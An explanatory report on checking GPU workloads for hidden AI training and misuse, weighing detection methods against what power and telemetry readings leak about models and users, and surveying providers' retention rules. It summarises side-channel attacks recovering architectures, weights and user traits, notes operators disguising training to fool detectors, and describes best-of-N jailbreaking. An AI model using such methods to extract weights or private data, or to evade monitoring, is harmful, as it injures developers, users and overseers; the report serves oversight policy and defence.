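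The time a GPU takes to solve one hash puzzle is a poor measure of how much of the GPU is free, because the search depends on luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the spread around that average is about as large as the average. Over 100 puzzles the uncertainty in the mean falls to about 10 per cent, which is low enough to detect that half the GPU is busy elsewhere, but not that a twentieth of it is.

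The team ran the puzzles on real GPUs alongside other work, including language-model inference, and found that the timings shifted with the load. They present these timings as rough indicators of use, not as proof. A late answer shows that the GPU was busy, but not whether it was training or serving users. The method is better suited to a narrower purpose, such as checking that chips an operator describes as spare are idle. It reveals almost nothing about the other work on the GPU, but it takes computing time and power from that work.

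### Trust in the reading and detail exposed

| Option | Who gains access | How easily a dishonest operator could falsify the reading | Detail exposed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported telemetry | The regulator | Very easily | Low to moderate, and the operator chooses | Measured, but with honest readings |
| Readings signed by the chip | The regulator | With difficulty, if the vendor's hardware is sound | The same as self-reported telemetry | No test on current chips |
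| Vendor fleet software | The chip vendor, and auditors for identity and location | With difficulty for the chip's identity, easily for power and utilisation | Moderate: a long record of each machine's use | In commercial use, but not as a test for training |
| Timed puzzles | Whoever sends the puzzles | With some effort | Very low | Measured on GPUs |
| Building meter | An inspector or regulator | Only by changing the work or the power system | Low: total load and the rhythm of the main job | Simulated |
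| Probe on one GPU | An inspector with access to the hardware | Only by changing the work or the power system | Potentially very high | Measured on one H200 |

Operators can also disguise the work itself, which in these experiments usually made training slower or less effective but sometimes defeated the detector.

The building meter does well on both scales, and if the simulated results hold up in a real data centre, it would be the sensible place to start. The checker could reserve GPU probes for sites where the meter's readings don't match the operator's account. Putting a probe on every GPU would hardly be practical, because at two bytes per reading, a probe taking 10 million readings a second produces about 1.7 terabytes a day.

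Random sampling would reduce the cost and the exposure. If a hidden run occupies a tenth of a cluster's GPUs, probes on 44 GPUs chosen at random have a 99 per cent chance of covering at least one that the run is using. This holds for a cluster of any size, as long as the operator can't find out which GPUs carry probes and move the work elsewhere.

Even a single probe collects far more than the check needs. In five seconds, software like Rahman and Tajdari's takes 45 readings from a GPU, and a building meter at the minimum speed takes 10 for the entire site. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 50 million readings from one GPU to choose among three labels. Other researchers have used power and electromagnetic traces to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks, so a developer would be right to ask what else an inspector could do with the recording.

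### Filtering the signal or reporting only the verdict

One response is to discard detail before anyone can store it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy hardly changed when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, from 10 million readings a second to about 39,000. Most of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so the checker does not need to record at the higher rate.

The filter should be a physical circuit in front of the recorder, because whoever controls software that discards the extra readings can decide to keep them. The circuit is still needed if the recorder takes fewer readings, since without it fast fluctuations appear in the recording as false slow ones, a problem known as aliasing. Kimpson's recorder had no such filter, and he calculates that aliased fluctuations could have outweighed the real signal while the GPU was idle.

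The 256-fold reduction doesn't measure how much safer the recording becomes. In Kimpson's tests, 99.3 per cent of the variation in a training trace lay below 20,000 cycles a second, so a filter at that level keeps nearly all the signal even though it removes nearly all the readings. What someone could still recover depends on where the secrets lie in the signal, which the accuracy of the training check doesn't measure.

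A sealed device could go further by analysing the current on the spot, reporting only a verdict and deleting the trace. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem, because the radiation from a nuclear warhead reveals its design. Britain and Norway built a prototype instrument that measured the radiation behind a barrier and showed inspectors only a red or green light.

The frequency of verdicts also affects how much they reveal. A verdict every five seconds, or 17,280 a day, is enough to show when each training run started, paused and resumed. A single verdict per day or week would conceal most of this and still be frequent enough to detect a run that lasts for months.

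Both sides must be able to trust the box. The developer will worry that it secretly stores or transmits the trace, while the checker will worry that someone has built it never to raise an alarm. They could have several identical devices made, let the checker pick one at random to install, and take the others apart together. The checker would also have to test the installed device regularly, because a corrupted monitor can fail unnoticed, as Kimpson's did. The operator could train a public model as a test without exposing anything confidential. The test should resemble the hardest cases the monitor has to catch, because in Kimpson's experiment a monitor that could no longer detect training hidden beside inference still raised an alarm for plain training.

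The device could keep the filtered trace for a few days, encrypted so that opening it requires a key from each side. If the developer disputed an alarm, the two sides could open the relevant minutes together. The more often they have to do this, the less confidentiality it preserves. At the rate in Kimpson's experiment, one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 44 probes would produce about 120 a day, and the two sides would be opening traces constantly. His monitor raised an alarm after three suspicious windows out of five. A frontier training run lasts for weeks, so a device meant to detect one could wait for several hours of suspicious readings before reporting anything.

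## What telemetry and power readings reveal about models and users

Researchers have shown that chip readings can reveal facts about a model and, in at least one experiment, about its users. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari use nine similar readings from NVML, which they call "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving because the monitoring software never opens the weights, training data or code. That is accurate about what the software reads, but it doesn't address what someone could infer from the readings afterwards.

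Telemetry and power readings can reveal details about models and users because different computations take different amounts of time, memory and energy. A workload classifier depends on the same differences, so readings that contained no information about the job would be private but useless for telling training from inference.

Some of the nine readings reveal a model's size with little analysis. When a server loads a model, the host copies the weights to the GPUs. One reading is the rate at which data arrives from the host, and adding it up over the load gives a rough total for the amount of data copied. If the total is 140 gigabytes, the model probably has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 billion at one byte. Memory in use is a weaker clue because serving software often reserves most of the memory in advance.

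*Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of side-channel attacks (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), divides the secrets at risk into a model's architecture, its weights and its users' inputs. The architecture can be described by a handful of numbers, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes. A signal that easily reveals the architecture may therefore carry far too little information to copy the weights.

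### The architecture

Power and temperature readings can be enough to tell some models apart. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) ran eight public language models from four families on an Nvidia A40, a data centre GPU. Using an ordinary user account, they recorded 100 two-minute traces of each model at seven readings a second. A neural network trained on these traces identified the right family 89 per cent of the time on average, and did about as well when another program was running on the same GPU. Within Google's T5 family, it always identified the right number of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that relate words to one another.

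Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker. Chaudhuri and colleagues also identified the architectures of image-recognition models, built lookalikes of two of them, and used these to alter pictures so that they fooled the original models about 93 per cent of the time.

The 89 per cent figure came from a small test under controlled conditions, though. Four of the eight language models were T5s, so someone who always answered "T5" would have been right half the time. For head counts, the network had only four options to choose from. The largest models had about 3 billion weights, each recording started with the GPU at 28°C, and the network had been trained on other recordings of every model in the test. An unreleased frontier model spread over hundreds of GPUs would be much harder to identify. However, a rival might settle for a rougher answer, such as whether a developer's new model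 is bigger than its last one.

Traffic between chips can also leak information about what users are running. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia GPUs in a server, on machines with older P100 and V100 chips. From NVLink's traffic counters and delays, they could tell which of 18 scientific and AI programs another user was running, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of up to 98 per cent. They could also tell which of 50 animated characters a graphics program was drawing, with a score of up to 92 per cent. On Google's cloud, they could identify the characters even from a separate virtual machine, with a score above 88 per cent.

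Zhang and colleagues could identify a drawing, which is plainly customer content, without opening a file. This matters for workload checks because a provider may want traffic readings to see whether GPUs are training together. The researchers did not test the newer switched connections that large AI servers use.

### The weights

Attacks on weights have achieved much less. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed an electromagnetic probe over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots and cameras, while it ran a two-layer image-recognition network. They recovered all 288 weights of the first layer and did not attack the second. They could choose the network's inputs, and needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average (the paper gives both figures).

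Horvath and colleagues' test on a language model was even narrower. They placed an antenna a metre from an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, with glass in between, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about 1.2 billion weights. In each of three matrices in the first layer, they assumed they already knew seven weights and tried to identify an eighth from 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. They call this a proof of concept and say exploiting it is not yet practical. The same antenna also clearly showed how many tokens the model generated, which would be more immediately useful to someone who wants to learn about a competitor's traffic.

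A thief may need only a small part of a model's weights. Many companies adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The secret weights can then be less than one per cent of the total, which Horvath and colleagues argue makes physical attacks more realistic.

### What users write

User text takes up far less space than weights, and some efficient models compute differently depending on the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each layer has many parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) tests whether someone who knows only which experts the model used can reconstruct the text.

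Nuriyev and Kulp used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. From these picks, a decoder trained on 100 million tokens recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens exactly in 32-token passages of web text. This works because the picks contain far more information than the text. They estimate that the picks for one token carry at most 206 bits, whereas identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18.

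Nuriyev and Kulp gave the decoder a complete record of the expert picks and did not try to obtain them from power or any other physical signal. Replacing some picks with random ones lowered the decoder's accuracy but did not stop it from reconstructing text. They did not establish how well the decoder works on long conversations, or on a different model from the one that supplied its training data. A provider might log expert picks to balance the load across its chips, and that log would come close to a transcript of its users' conversations. Nuriyev and Kulp advise protecting such records as carefully as the text itself.

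In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate people's ages from GPU power draw, a reading that a monitor might really take. They gave comments by synthetic authors to Granite-4.0-H-Tiny and tried to estimate each author's age. Like some other newer models, it compresses earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, the recurrent state, and keeps using it as the conversation continues. The observer could not see the comments or the model's answers, but an ordinary account on the machine let it read the power draw of the whole GPU, an A100, every 20 milliseconds.

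On 60 authors who were not in its training data, the estimator's average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age from the training data every time. In a more realistic version, where the service kept complete sessions and a single client both sent the requests and read the power, the error rose to 9.6 years, still a little better than guessing the median.

The estimator relied on when the power fell and barely used the power level. The private text affected which experts the model ran later, extra experts made the work take longer, and a fall in power showed when the work had finished. To measure these small delays, the researchers ran the same public text repeatedly and compared the results with reference sessions, which took about 320 seconds per author. A monitor that only watches ordinary traffic doesn't get these controlled repetitions.

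Reading the power less often would give limited protection. One reading a second would add an average timing error of about a quarter of a second, and the estimator already worked despite an error of about 0.3 seconds. Making every computation take the same time would not be a complete defence either. Fu and colleagues built a test circuit that always performed the same steps, but by measuring its power directly, they correctly identified a private fact with four possible values for 51 of 64 people.

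*SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) obtained more detailed results from a signal that telemetry does not contain. It targeted sparse attention, in which a model uses only the most relevant parts of a long prompt. A hostile program on the same GPU timed its own memory accesses to infer which parts the model was using. On three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the program correctly identified facts about the user's query, including which of 60 illnesses it concerned, 90.9 per cent of the time on average. The program also recovered 87.3 per cent of the tokens in the answers, choosing from a limited list of candidates prepared beforehand. The attack required the service to use a fixed prompt template that the attacker knew.

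Someone may not need access to the GPU to learn what a conversation is about. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers infer the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the answer, without decrypting them. The method also works on services that send several tokens at a time.

Cloud contracts generally let a provider record packet sizes as data about use of the service. A provider checking whether a customer is training a model may want to know how much data the customer's cluster exchanges with the internet. Hourly totals would be enough for this, and they contain far less about any one conversation than a log of individual packets.

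### A hostile neighbour and a lawful monitor

Most of these researchers assumed an attacker who shares a machine with the victim. The table compares the signals they used with those a workload check would probably collect.

| Study | What the researchers recovered | Signal and hardware | Would a workload check collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Model family, 89%; head or layer count from a short list, 100% | Power and temperature of an A40, read from an ordinary account | Yes, though perhaps less often |
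| Zhang and colleagues | Program, up to 98%; animated character, up to 92% (F1 scores) | NVLink counters and delays on P100 and V100 servers | Possibly, as traffic totals |
| Horvath and colleagues | All 288 first-layer weights of a small image network | Electromagnetic probe over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano | No |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | 91.2% of tokens in short passages | Complete record of expert picks in gpt-oss-20b | Only if the provider logs the picks |
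| Fu and colleagues | Age, with an average error of 7.8 or 9.6 years against 11.3 for the median | Whole-GPU power of an A100 during repeated requests | The power, yes; the repeated requests, no |
| Chen and colleagues | Facts about queries, 90.9%; answer tokens, 87.3% | Memory timing by a program on the same GPU | No |
| *Whisper Leak* | Topic of a prompt | Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | Only if the provider logs individual packets |

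A compute provider is in most respects better placed than a hostile neighbour to learn from these readings. It can record every GPU for months, it knows the customer's name, and it can run public models on identical hardware to see what their readings look like. If customers have to declare their workloads, the declarations also give it labelled examples. Contracts and audits limit what an honest provider does with the readings, but the readings still contain the same information, and an employee or a thief may ignore the contract.

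The usual defences also assume the threat is another tenant. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest letting only administrators read power and temperature, but this would not keep the readings from the monitor, which is either the administrator or gets its data from one.

When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, the company told them that operators should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and multi-instance GPU (MIG), which divides one GPU among several tenants. The A40 that Chaudhuri's team used does not support MIG, but Fu and colleagues confirmed on an A100 that a tenant with a single partition could read the power draw of the whole device.

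Nvidia's advice creates a problem for any workload check that relies on NVML. With MIG, the provider can solve it fairly easily by hiding the readings from tenants and keeping them for itself. With confidential computing, the customer is trying to protect its work from the provider, so letting the provider keep detailed readings would defeat part of the purpose. The check would then need coarser readings or some other kind of evidence.

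Fu and colleagues want operators of partitioned GPUs to treat whole-device power readings as tenant data. Providers that did so could no longer handle them as routine maintenance records.

None of these experiments measured the leakage from a working monitoring scheme. They show that a signal can reveal a secret when someone records it in enough detail and analyses it with that secret in mind. A scheme might keep only hourly averages or a score. Someone looking for a model's architecture would want two minutes of power data at seven readings a second, while someone looking for a launch date would want a year of hourly averages.

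### The most that the readings could carry

Low-rate readings from one GPU contain too little data to reveal all of a large model's weights in any practical time. Suppose a monitor takes nine readings a second and rounds each to one of 1,024 levels, which takes 10 bits, so it records 90 bits a second. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each contains 1.12×10^12 bits. Even if every recorded bit revealed one bit of the weights, collecting them all from one GPU's readings would take about 394 years.

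The same calculation gives very different answers for other recordings:

| Recording | Bits per second | Minimum time to carry 1.12×10^12 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nine readings a second, 10 bits each, one GPU | 90 | 394 years |
| The same, with 32 bits per reading | 288 | 123 years |
| Nine readings a second, 10 bits each, 1,000 GPUs | 90,000 | 144 days |
| External probe, 10 million readings a second, 12 bits each | 120 million | 2.6 hours |
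| The same probe with 1/256 of the readings | About 470,000 | 28 days |
| One yes-or-no verdict a day | About 0.00001 | 3 billion years |

These times are limits on capacity, so a short time does not mean that anyone could copy the model that quickly. A power reading reflects millions of calculations at once, plus room temperature and sensor noise, and it may be impossible to separate out individual weights however long someone records. A long time is more informative, because no analysis can extract more bits than the recording contains.

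The external probe has no such protection. Its capacity would allow a full copy in an afternoon, so its safety depends only on how hard the signal is to interpret. Gargiulo and Kulp could discard all but one in 256 of their readings with little effect on classification, which would raise the minimum time for a full copy to 28 days. If the probe also recorded for only five seconds in each hour, the minimum would be about 55 years. This is a good reason to record slowly and occasionally when the monitor is looking for a training run that lasts for months.

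The limit weakens as the number of GPUs grows. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs. A monitor recording 90 bits a second from each GPU would have collected as many bits in 51 days as the finished weights contain at 16 bits per weight. Most of those bits would have been repetitive, since the GPUs were doing nearly the same work, but the number of bits alone would no longer rule out a copy of the weights.

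This argument is also weaker when the thief needs to steal less data. A compressed copy at 4 bits per weight would cut the 394 years to 99. If the secret is a LoRA add-on with 20 million weights at 16 bits, the minimum for a single GPU is 41 days, so companies that fine-tune public models can rely on this argument much less than companies that train their own.

The limited data rate of the readings does not protect small secrets. At 90 bits a second, a single second of readings could hold a layer count between 1 and 128, which takes 7 bits, or a topic from a list of 1,000, which takes 10. The protection for text depends on how fast the GPU produces it. A good language model can compress ordinary English to roughly 3 bits a token, so a 500-token answer would need about 17 seconds of readings. If the GPU is producing 2,000 tokens a second for many users at once, the text comes to about 6,000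 bits a second, and the readings cannot carry all of it. They could still reveal that most of those users were asking for long answers.

### Keeping less

A provider can reduce what leaks by taking readings less often, rounding them, deleting them sooner, or classifying the job on the server and keeping only the classification. These steps protect against different risks.

Less frequent readings hide fast patterns, such as the timing of individual requests. But hourly averages kept for a year would still show when a service launched and how quickly its use grew. Rounding the readings hides small differences between similar models. For a 700-watt GPU, recording power to the nearest 10 watts leaves about 70 levels, or roughly 6 bits. That rounding would barely affect Fu and colleagues' age estimator, because it relied on detecting when power fell sharply.

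Deleting the readings limits how much information a provider holds. One day of the nine readings at 10 bits each comes to less than a megabyte per GPU, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights of the 70-billion-weight model. A provider that deleted the readings within seconds and kept only a classifier's score would hold far less. A score from 0 to 100 takes 7 bits, so one score every 30 seconds would be about a quarter of a bit per second. The provider would still have to protect the readings until it deleted them.

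*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this approach can achieve when nobody needs to know which customer a reading came from. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Nvidia wanted chip designers to learn how people use GPUs in practice without learning what any one person runs.

In their system, each GPU measures only an occasional kernel (a small program that runs on the chip). It adds the measurements to a histogram, which counts how many fell within each of 128 ranges, and encrypts the counts so that only the chip designer can decrypt them. It then sends the encrypted counts to a separate aggregation server through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address.

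The encryption is additively homomorphic, so the server can add numbers without decrypting them. If one GPU reports a count of 40 and another reports 25, the server can produce an encrypted 65. The chip designer decrypts only the totals. Each GPU also sends a fingerprint computed from the sequence of kernels, so that reports from the same program can be grouped without giving the server or the designer the program's name or code.

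Sparse sampling works because many people contribute. If each run samples one kernel in 100, a single run has a 99 per cent chance of missing any particular kernel, but the chance that 1,000 runs all miss it is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99^1000). In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, McDougall and colleagues covered more than 99 per cent of applications within eight hours, with an average slowdown of 0.045 per cent. They considered differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that no individual's contribution stands out, but found the noise distorted the detailed distributions they needed.

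A regulator could borrow parts of Penrose's design. Each GPU could classify its own work and send an encrypted 1 for training or 0 for anything else. The regulator would then learn what share of a country's chips were being used for training, without learning whose they were. But a workload check usually has to identify a particular customer, and Penrose is designed to make that impossible.

The aggregation scheme's privacy also depends on how many companies run the same program. If only one company runs a program, the total for that program is the company's own data, and anyone who has a copy of the program can compute its fingerprint and look for a match. This may well be the case for a frontier training run. McDougall and colleagues also assume that the aggregation server and the chip designer follow the rules and don't pool their information. The encryption doesn't stop a dishonest GPU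 owner from submitting false counts, and it makes false counts harder to notice.

### Measuring what a scheme gives away

A scheme's designers can test for leakage directly by giving analysts exactly the data the scheme keeps and seeing how well the analysts can guess facts it is supposed to protect.

The developer and the regulator should agree on those facts before the test. For a training cluster, they might include the number of weights and layers and the date the run finished. For an inference service, they might include the number of active users, the average answer length and the subject of a conversation. An independent laboratory could run the test on public models with invented users, so that no real secrets are at risk.

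The analysts should have whatever a real monitor would have, including the customer's bill and labelled recordings from the same type of GPU. They should make one set of guesses from this background knowledge and another after seeing the retained data. The leak is the gain in accuracy from the first set to the second. For Chaudhuri and colleagues' language models, accuracy would be 89 per cent, against the 50 per cent that anyone could get by always answering "T5". For head counts within the T5 family, it would be 100 per cent against 25 per cent, which is a much larger leak even though 89 and 100 per cent look similar.

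The test should also include models that are missing from the analysts' examples. Describing an unfamiliar model is a different task from recognising another recording of a familiar one, and developers care most about models they have not released.

Small tests can mislead. In the more controlled of their two age experiments, with 60 authors, Fu and colleagues could only place the average error between 6.0 and 9.8 years. A developer might accept a scheme only if it raised the analysts' success at naming a layer count by less than 5 percentage points, from 25 per cent. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 500 independent test jobs.

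The designers would repeat the test at different settings, such as readings every second, minute and hour, and measure how well the scheme still detects training at each. If minute averages reveal nearly as many hidden runs as one-second readings, and the analysts can only guess at the confidential details, there is no good reason to keep the one-second readings. It is also possible that no setting gives both good detection and little leakage, but the developer and the regulator would then know how much leakage they must accept for a given level of detection.

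A good test result will not last indefinitely, because methods of analysis improve. Horvath and colleagues needed at most a few hundred thousand recordings to extract weights, while an earlier attack, published in 2025, needed millions. Better methods also reveal more from old recordings, and Nvidia's fleet service keeps readings for a year by default. A provider that keeps them that long should repeat the test at least once a year with the best methods then available, and include the oldest readings it still holds.

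## Checking inference for misuse and the personal data it carries

Telemetry can show that a customer is serving a language model and roughly how busy the service is, but not what people are using it for. An engineer asking how to repair a flaw in a hospital's software and a criminal asking how to exploit it use the same weights. If both prompts are 500 tokens long and both answers are 800, the chips do almost the same arithmetic in almost the same time. A very short answer might be a refusal or a reply to a simple question. Researchers have inferred the topic of a prompt from packet sizes and timing, but the topic would not distinguish the engineer from the criminal because both are asking about the same flaw.

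Even someone who reads a conversation may not be able to tell misuse from legitimate use. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student, but the two together may point to a planned attack.

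Detecting misuse therefore usually means reading prompts and answers, and often comparing many of them. The same text contains patients' symptoms, clients' legal problems and employees' complaints about their managers. Most of these people never signed a contract with a cloud company, and many don't know which one handles their data.

### One patient's message

Suppose a patient writes in the chat window on a hospital's website that she has stopped taking her antidepressants and that her manager is asking why she is missing shifts. The hospital buys the chatbot from a small company. The company runs its software on a rented cloud server and sends each message to a large model through an API, the interface that lets one company's program use another company's model.

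The message leaves her phone encrypted, and the chatbot company's server decrypts it. The software adds instructions for the model and perhaps her medication list from the hospital's records. The server then encrypts this longer prompt and sends it to the model company. If the chatbot company uses OpenAI's American or European regional address, the network company Cloudflare decrypts the request on the way in, according to OpenAI.

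Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that anyone with privileged access to the model company's machine can read the prompt while the model processes it, unless the service runs on confidential computing hardware.

| Who | What it could read | What it ordinarily reads |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's internet provider | Sizes and timing of encrypted packets | The same |
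| The hospital | The conversation, if the chatbot company shares it | Perhaps a copy in her medical record |
| The chatbot company | The conversation and any records it adds | Logs, when staff investigate a fault or complaint |
| The cloud that rents out the server | Everything in the server's memory, through the hypervisor | Billing and usage records |
| A network company that decrypts requests | The prompt and the answer | Little beyond what it needs to route and protect traffic |
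| The model company | The prompt and the answer | Automated checks on the text; staff may read some flagged cases |

The chatbot company could instead download an open-weight model and run it on rented GPUs. The model company is then no longer involved, and only the chatbot company screens the conversation for misuse. The patient can't tell from the chat window which arrangement she is using.

A company that sells access to its own model already handles the text in its software, wrote the rules for using the model, and can block an answer before the user sees it. A company that rents out machines would have to read a tenant's memory to see that text, and its contract normally forbids this. It also holds far more than AI conversations, since the same cloud may store a hospital's email and X-rays. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run both kinds of business, so a single supplier may screen a hospital's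 use of its model service but not look into the servers the hospital rents.

US health-privacy law requires the hospital to sign an agreement with any company that handles patient data on its behalf, and that company must do the same with its subcontractors. OpenAI and Anthropic both sign such agreements for some services. OpenAI's doesn't cover web searches with live internet access, so if a chatbot looked up a drug interaction that way, the agreement might not cover the patient details it sent.

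The patient would generally have less protection if she asked ChatGPT herself. The health-privacy law normally doesn't apply when people use a consumer product on their own, and OpenAI offers zero data retention (an agreement not to store prompts and answers after replying) only to eligible businesses.

### What the model companies keep

Model companies run automated classifiers that score text for signs of misuse such as cyberattacks, weapons development or child abuse. The companies differ mainly in how long they keep the text and who may read it.

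| Service | Text the company stores | When staff may read it | How a business can limit storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and answers in abuse logs, usually for up to 30 days | To investigate suspected abuse | Approval for zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring |
| Anthropic's most capable models, under the June 2026 rule | Prompts and answers for 30 days | Mainly when automated systems flag something; Anthropic records every access | Storage in the customer's own cloud, under a system announced in September |
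| Google Cloud's model service (2025 guidance) | Prompts that automated tools flag, for up to 90 days | When assessing a flagged prompt | Invoiced customers are exempt from the logging; others can request an exemption |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure (early 2025) | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days | When automated systems flag possible abuse | Approval for modified abuse monitoring |

Google's arrangement stores the least by default, because an ordinary prompt never enters the abuse log. It also exempts many of Google's largest customers, who generally pay by invoice. For Azure, Microsoft employee Singh (2025) told a customer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that the stored text stayed within Azure and that OpenAI, which built the model, had no access to it.

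Providers may keep some customer data even under a zero-data-retention agreement. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspect image for manual review, including for customers with zero retention, because US law requires it to report such material. With such an agreement in place, Anthropic may still store text when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

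Other exceptions depend on how the customer builds its product. If the chatbot company uploads a patient's test results through either company's file service, the file can stay there until someone deletes it. OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours to avoid processing the same text twice. If a hospital asks only whether its supplier "has zero retention", the supplier could easily answer yes truthfully while patient files remain in storage.

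OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after notifying those customers in writing. It may then keep the text in encrypted logs that staff may read only if the law requires it. It may instead let staff read text that classifiers have flagged, but only to investigate or prevent severe risks. The hospital might not hear about either change unless its contract requires the chatbot company to pass on the notice.

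#### Anthropic's June rule

Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models on 9 June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the 30-day rule to Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stopped 99 per cent of variations and its mistakes were independent, 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If a system discards each request after scoring it, the attack might look like unrelated failures and, eventually, one harmless request.

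By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the text or the law requires longer storage. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to keep flagged text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

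Where the text is stored depends on how the customer buys the model. If a chatbot company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the stored text stays in AWS, and if it uses Claude through Google's platform, the text stays in Google Cloud. But if it uses Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the text.

Courts can override any of these retention periods. In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. The order didn't affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI didn't store their text.

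### The disputes of autumn 2026

#### Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen

Some of Anthropic's large customers objected to the June rule because they feared for their trade secrets. In mid-September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that companies doing sensitive work had begun demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of the models.

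According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, reportedly barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, reportedly wanted an irrevocable guarantee of zero retention before offering Anthropic's models through its products.

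These accounts come from people familiar with the matter, and none of the companies immediately responded to Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees, though both collect anonymised metadata to improve their products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that it is hard to establish exactly what that metadata contains.

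The change in Anthropic's retention policy is documented, but neither Reuters nor Tom's Hardware reports a case in which Anthropic trained on text it had kept for safety checks. Customers still have reason to be cautious, because someone could steal a log or a court could demand it despite a promise not to train on it.

#### The Codex sessions

The other dispute concerns a mathematician's unpublished work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for almost a year. They had used both companies' models and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

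Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to his account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but when he asked again about training, he "did not get an answer".

OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

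Nobody has established that the drafts influenced the model. Buckmaster himself says he has no evidence that they did (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*). OpenAI may train on Codex content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it excludes business accounts and the API. Live Science reported that it was unclear which kind of agreement covered Buckmaster's use. The dates don't settle the question either, since the pair made their breakthrough on 15 August and OpenAI began training the internal model on 28 August.

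De-identification also does little to protect a researcher whose secret is an idea. Removing a patient's name from a conversation can protect her, at least if her illness is common, but a mathematician's draft still contains his idea after his name is removed. The same is true of a chip design or an unreleased model's architecture. A company with such secrets needs a promise that covers derived and de-identified data as well as identifiable text.

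OpenAI put thousands of agents to work partly because it had heard a rumour that someone had succeeded, and Willison wonders whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists is now enough to set off an expensive race to find it. A monitoring record could have a similar effect even if it revealed only that a laboratory had stopped a long search or suddenly moved all its chips to one project.

### Leaving the text with the customer

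OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded to customers' objections with automated screening that doesn't require them to hold the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August. Under zero retention, the conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems examine related conversations together. If they find a problem, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI's staff get only its category and severity. OpenAI can restrict the customer on that basis, and a customer that wants to appeal may choose to show OpenAI the text.

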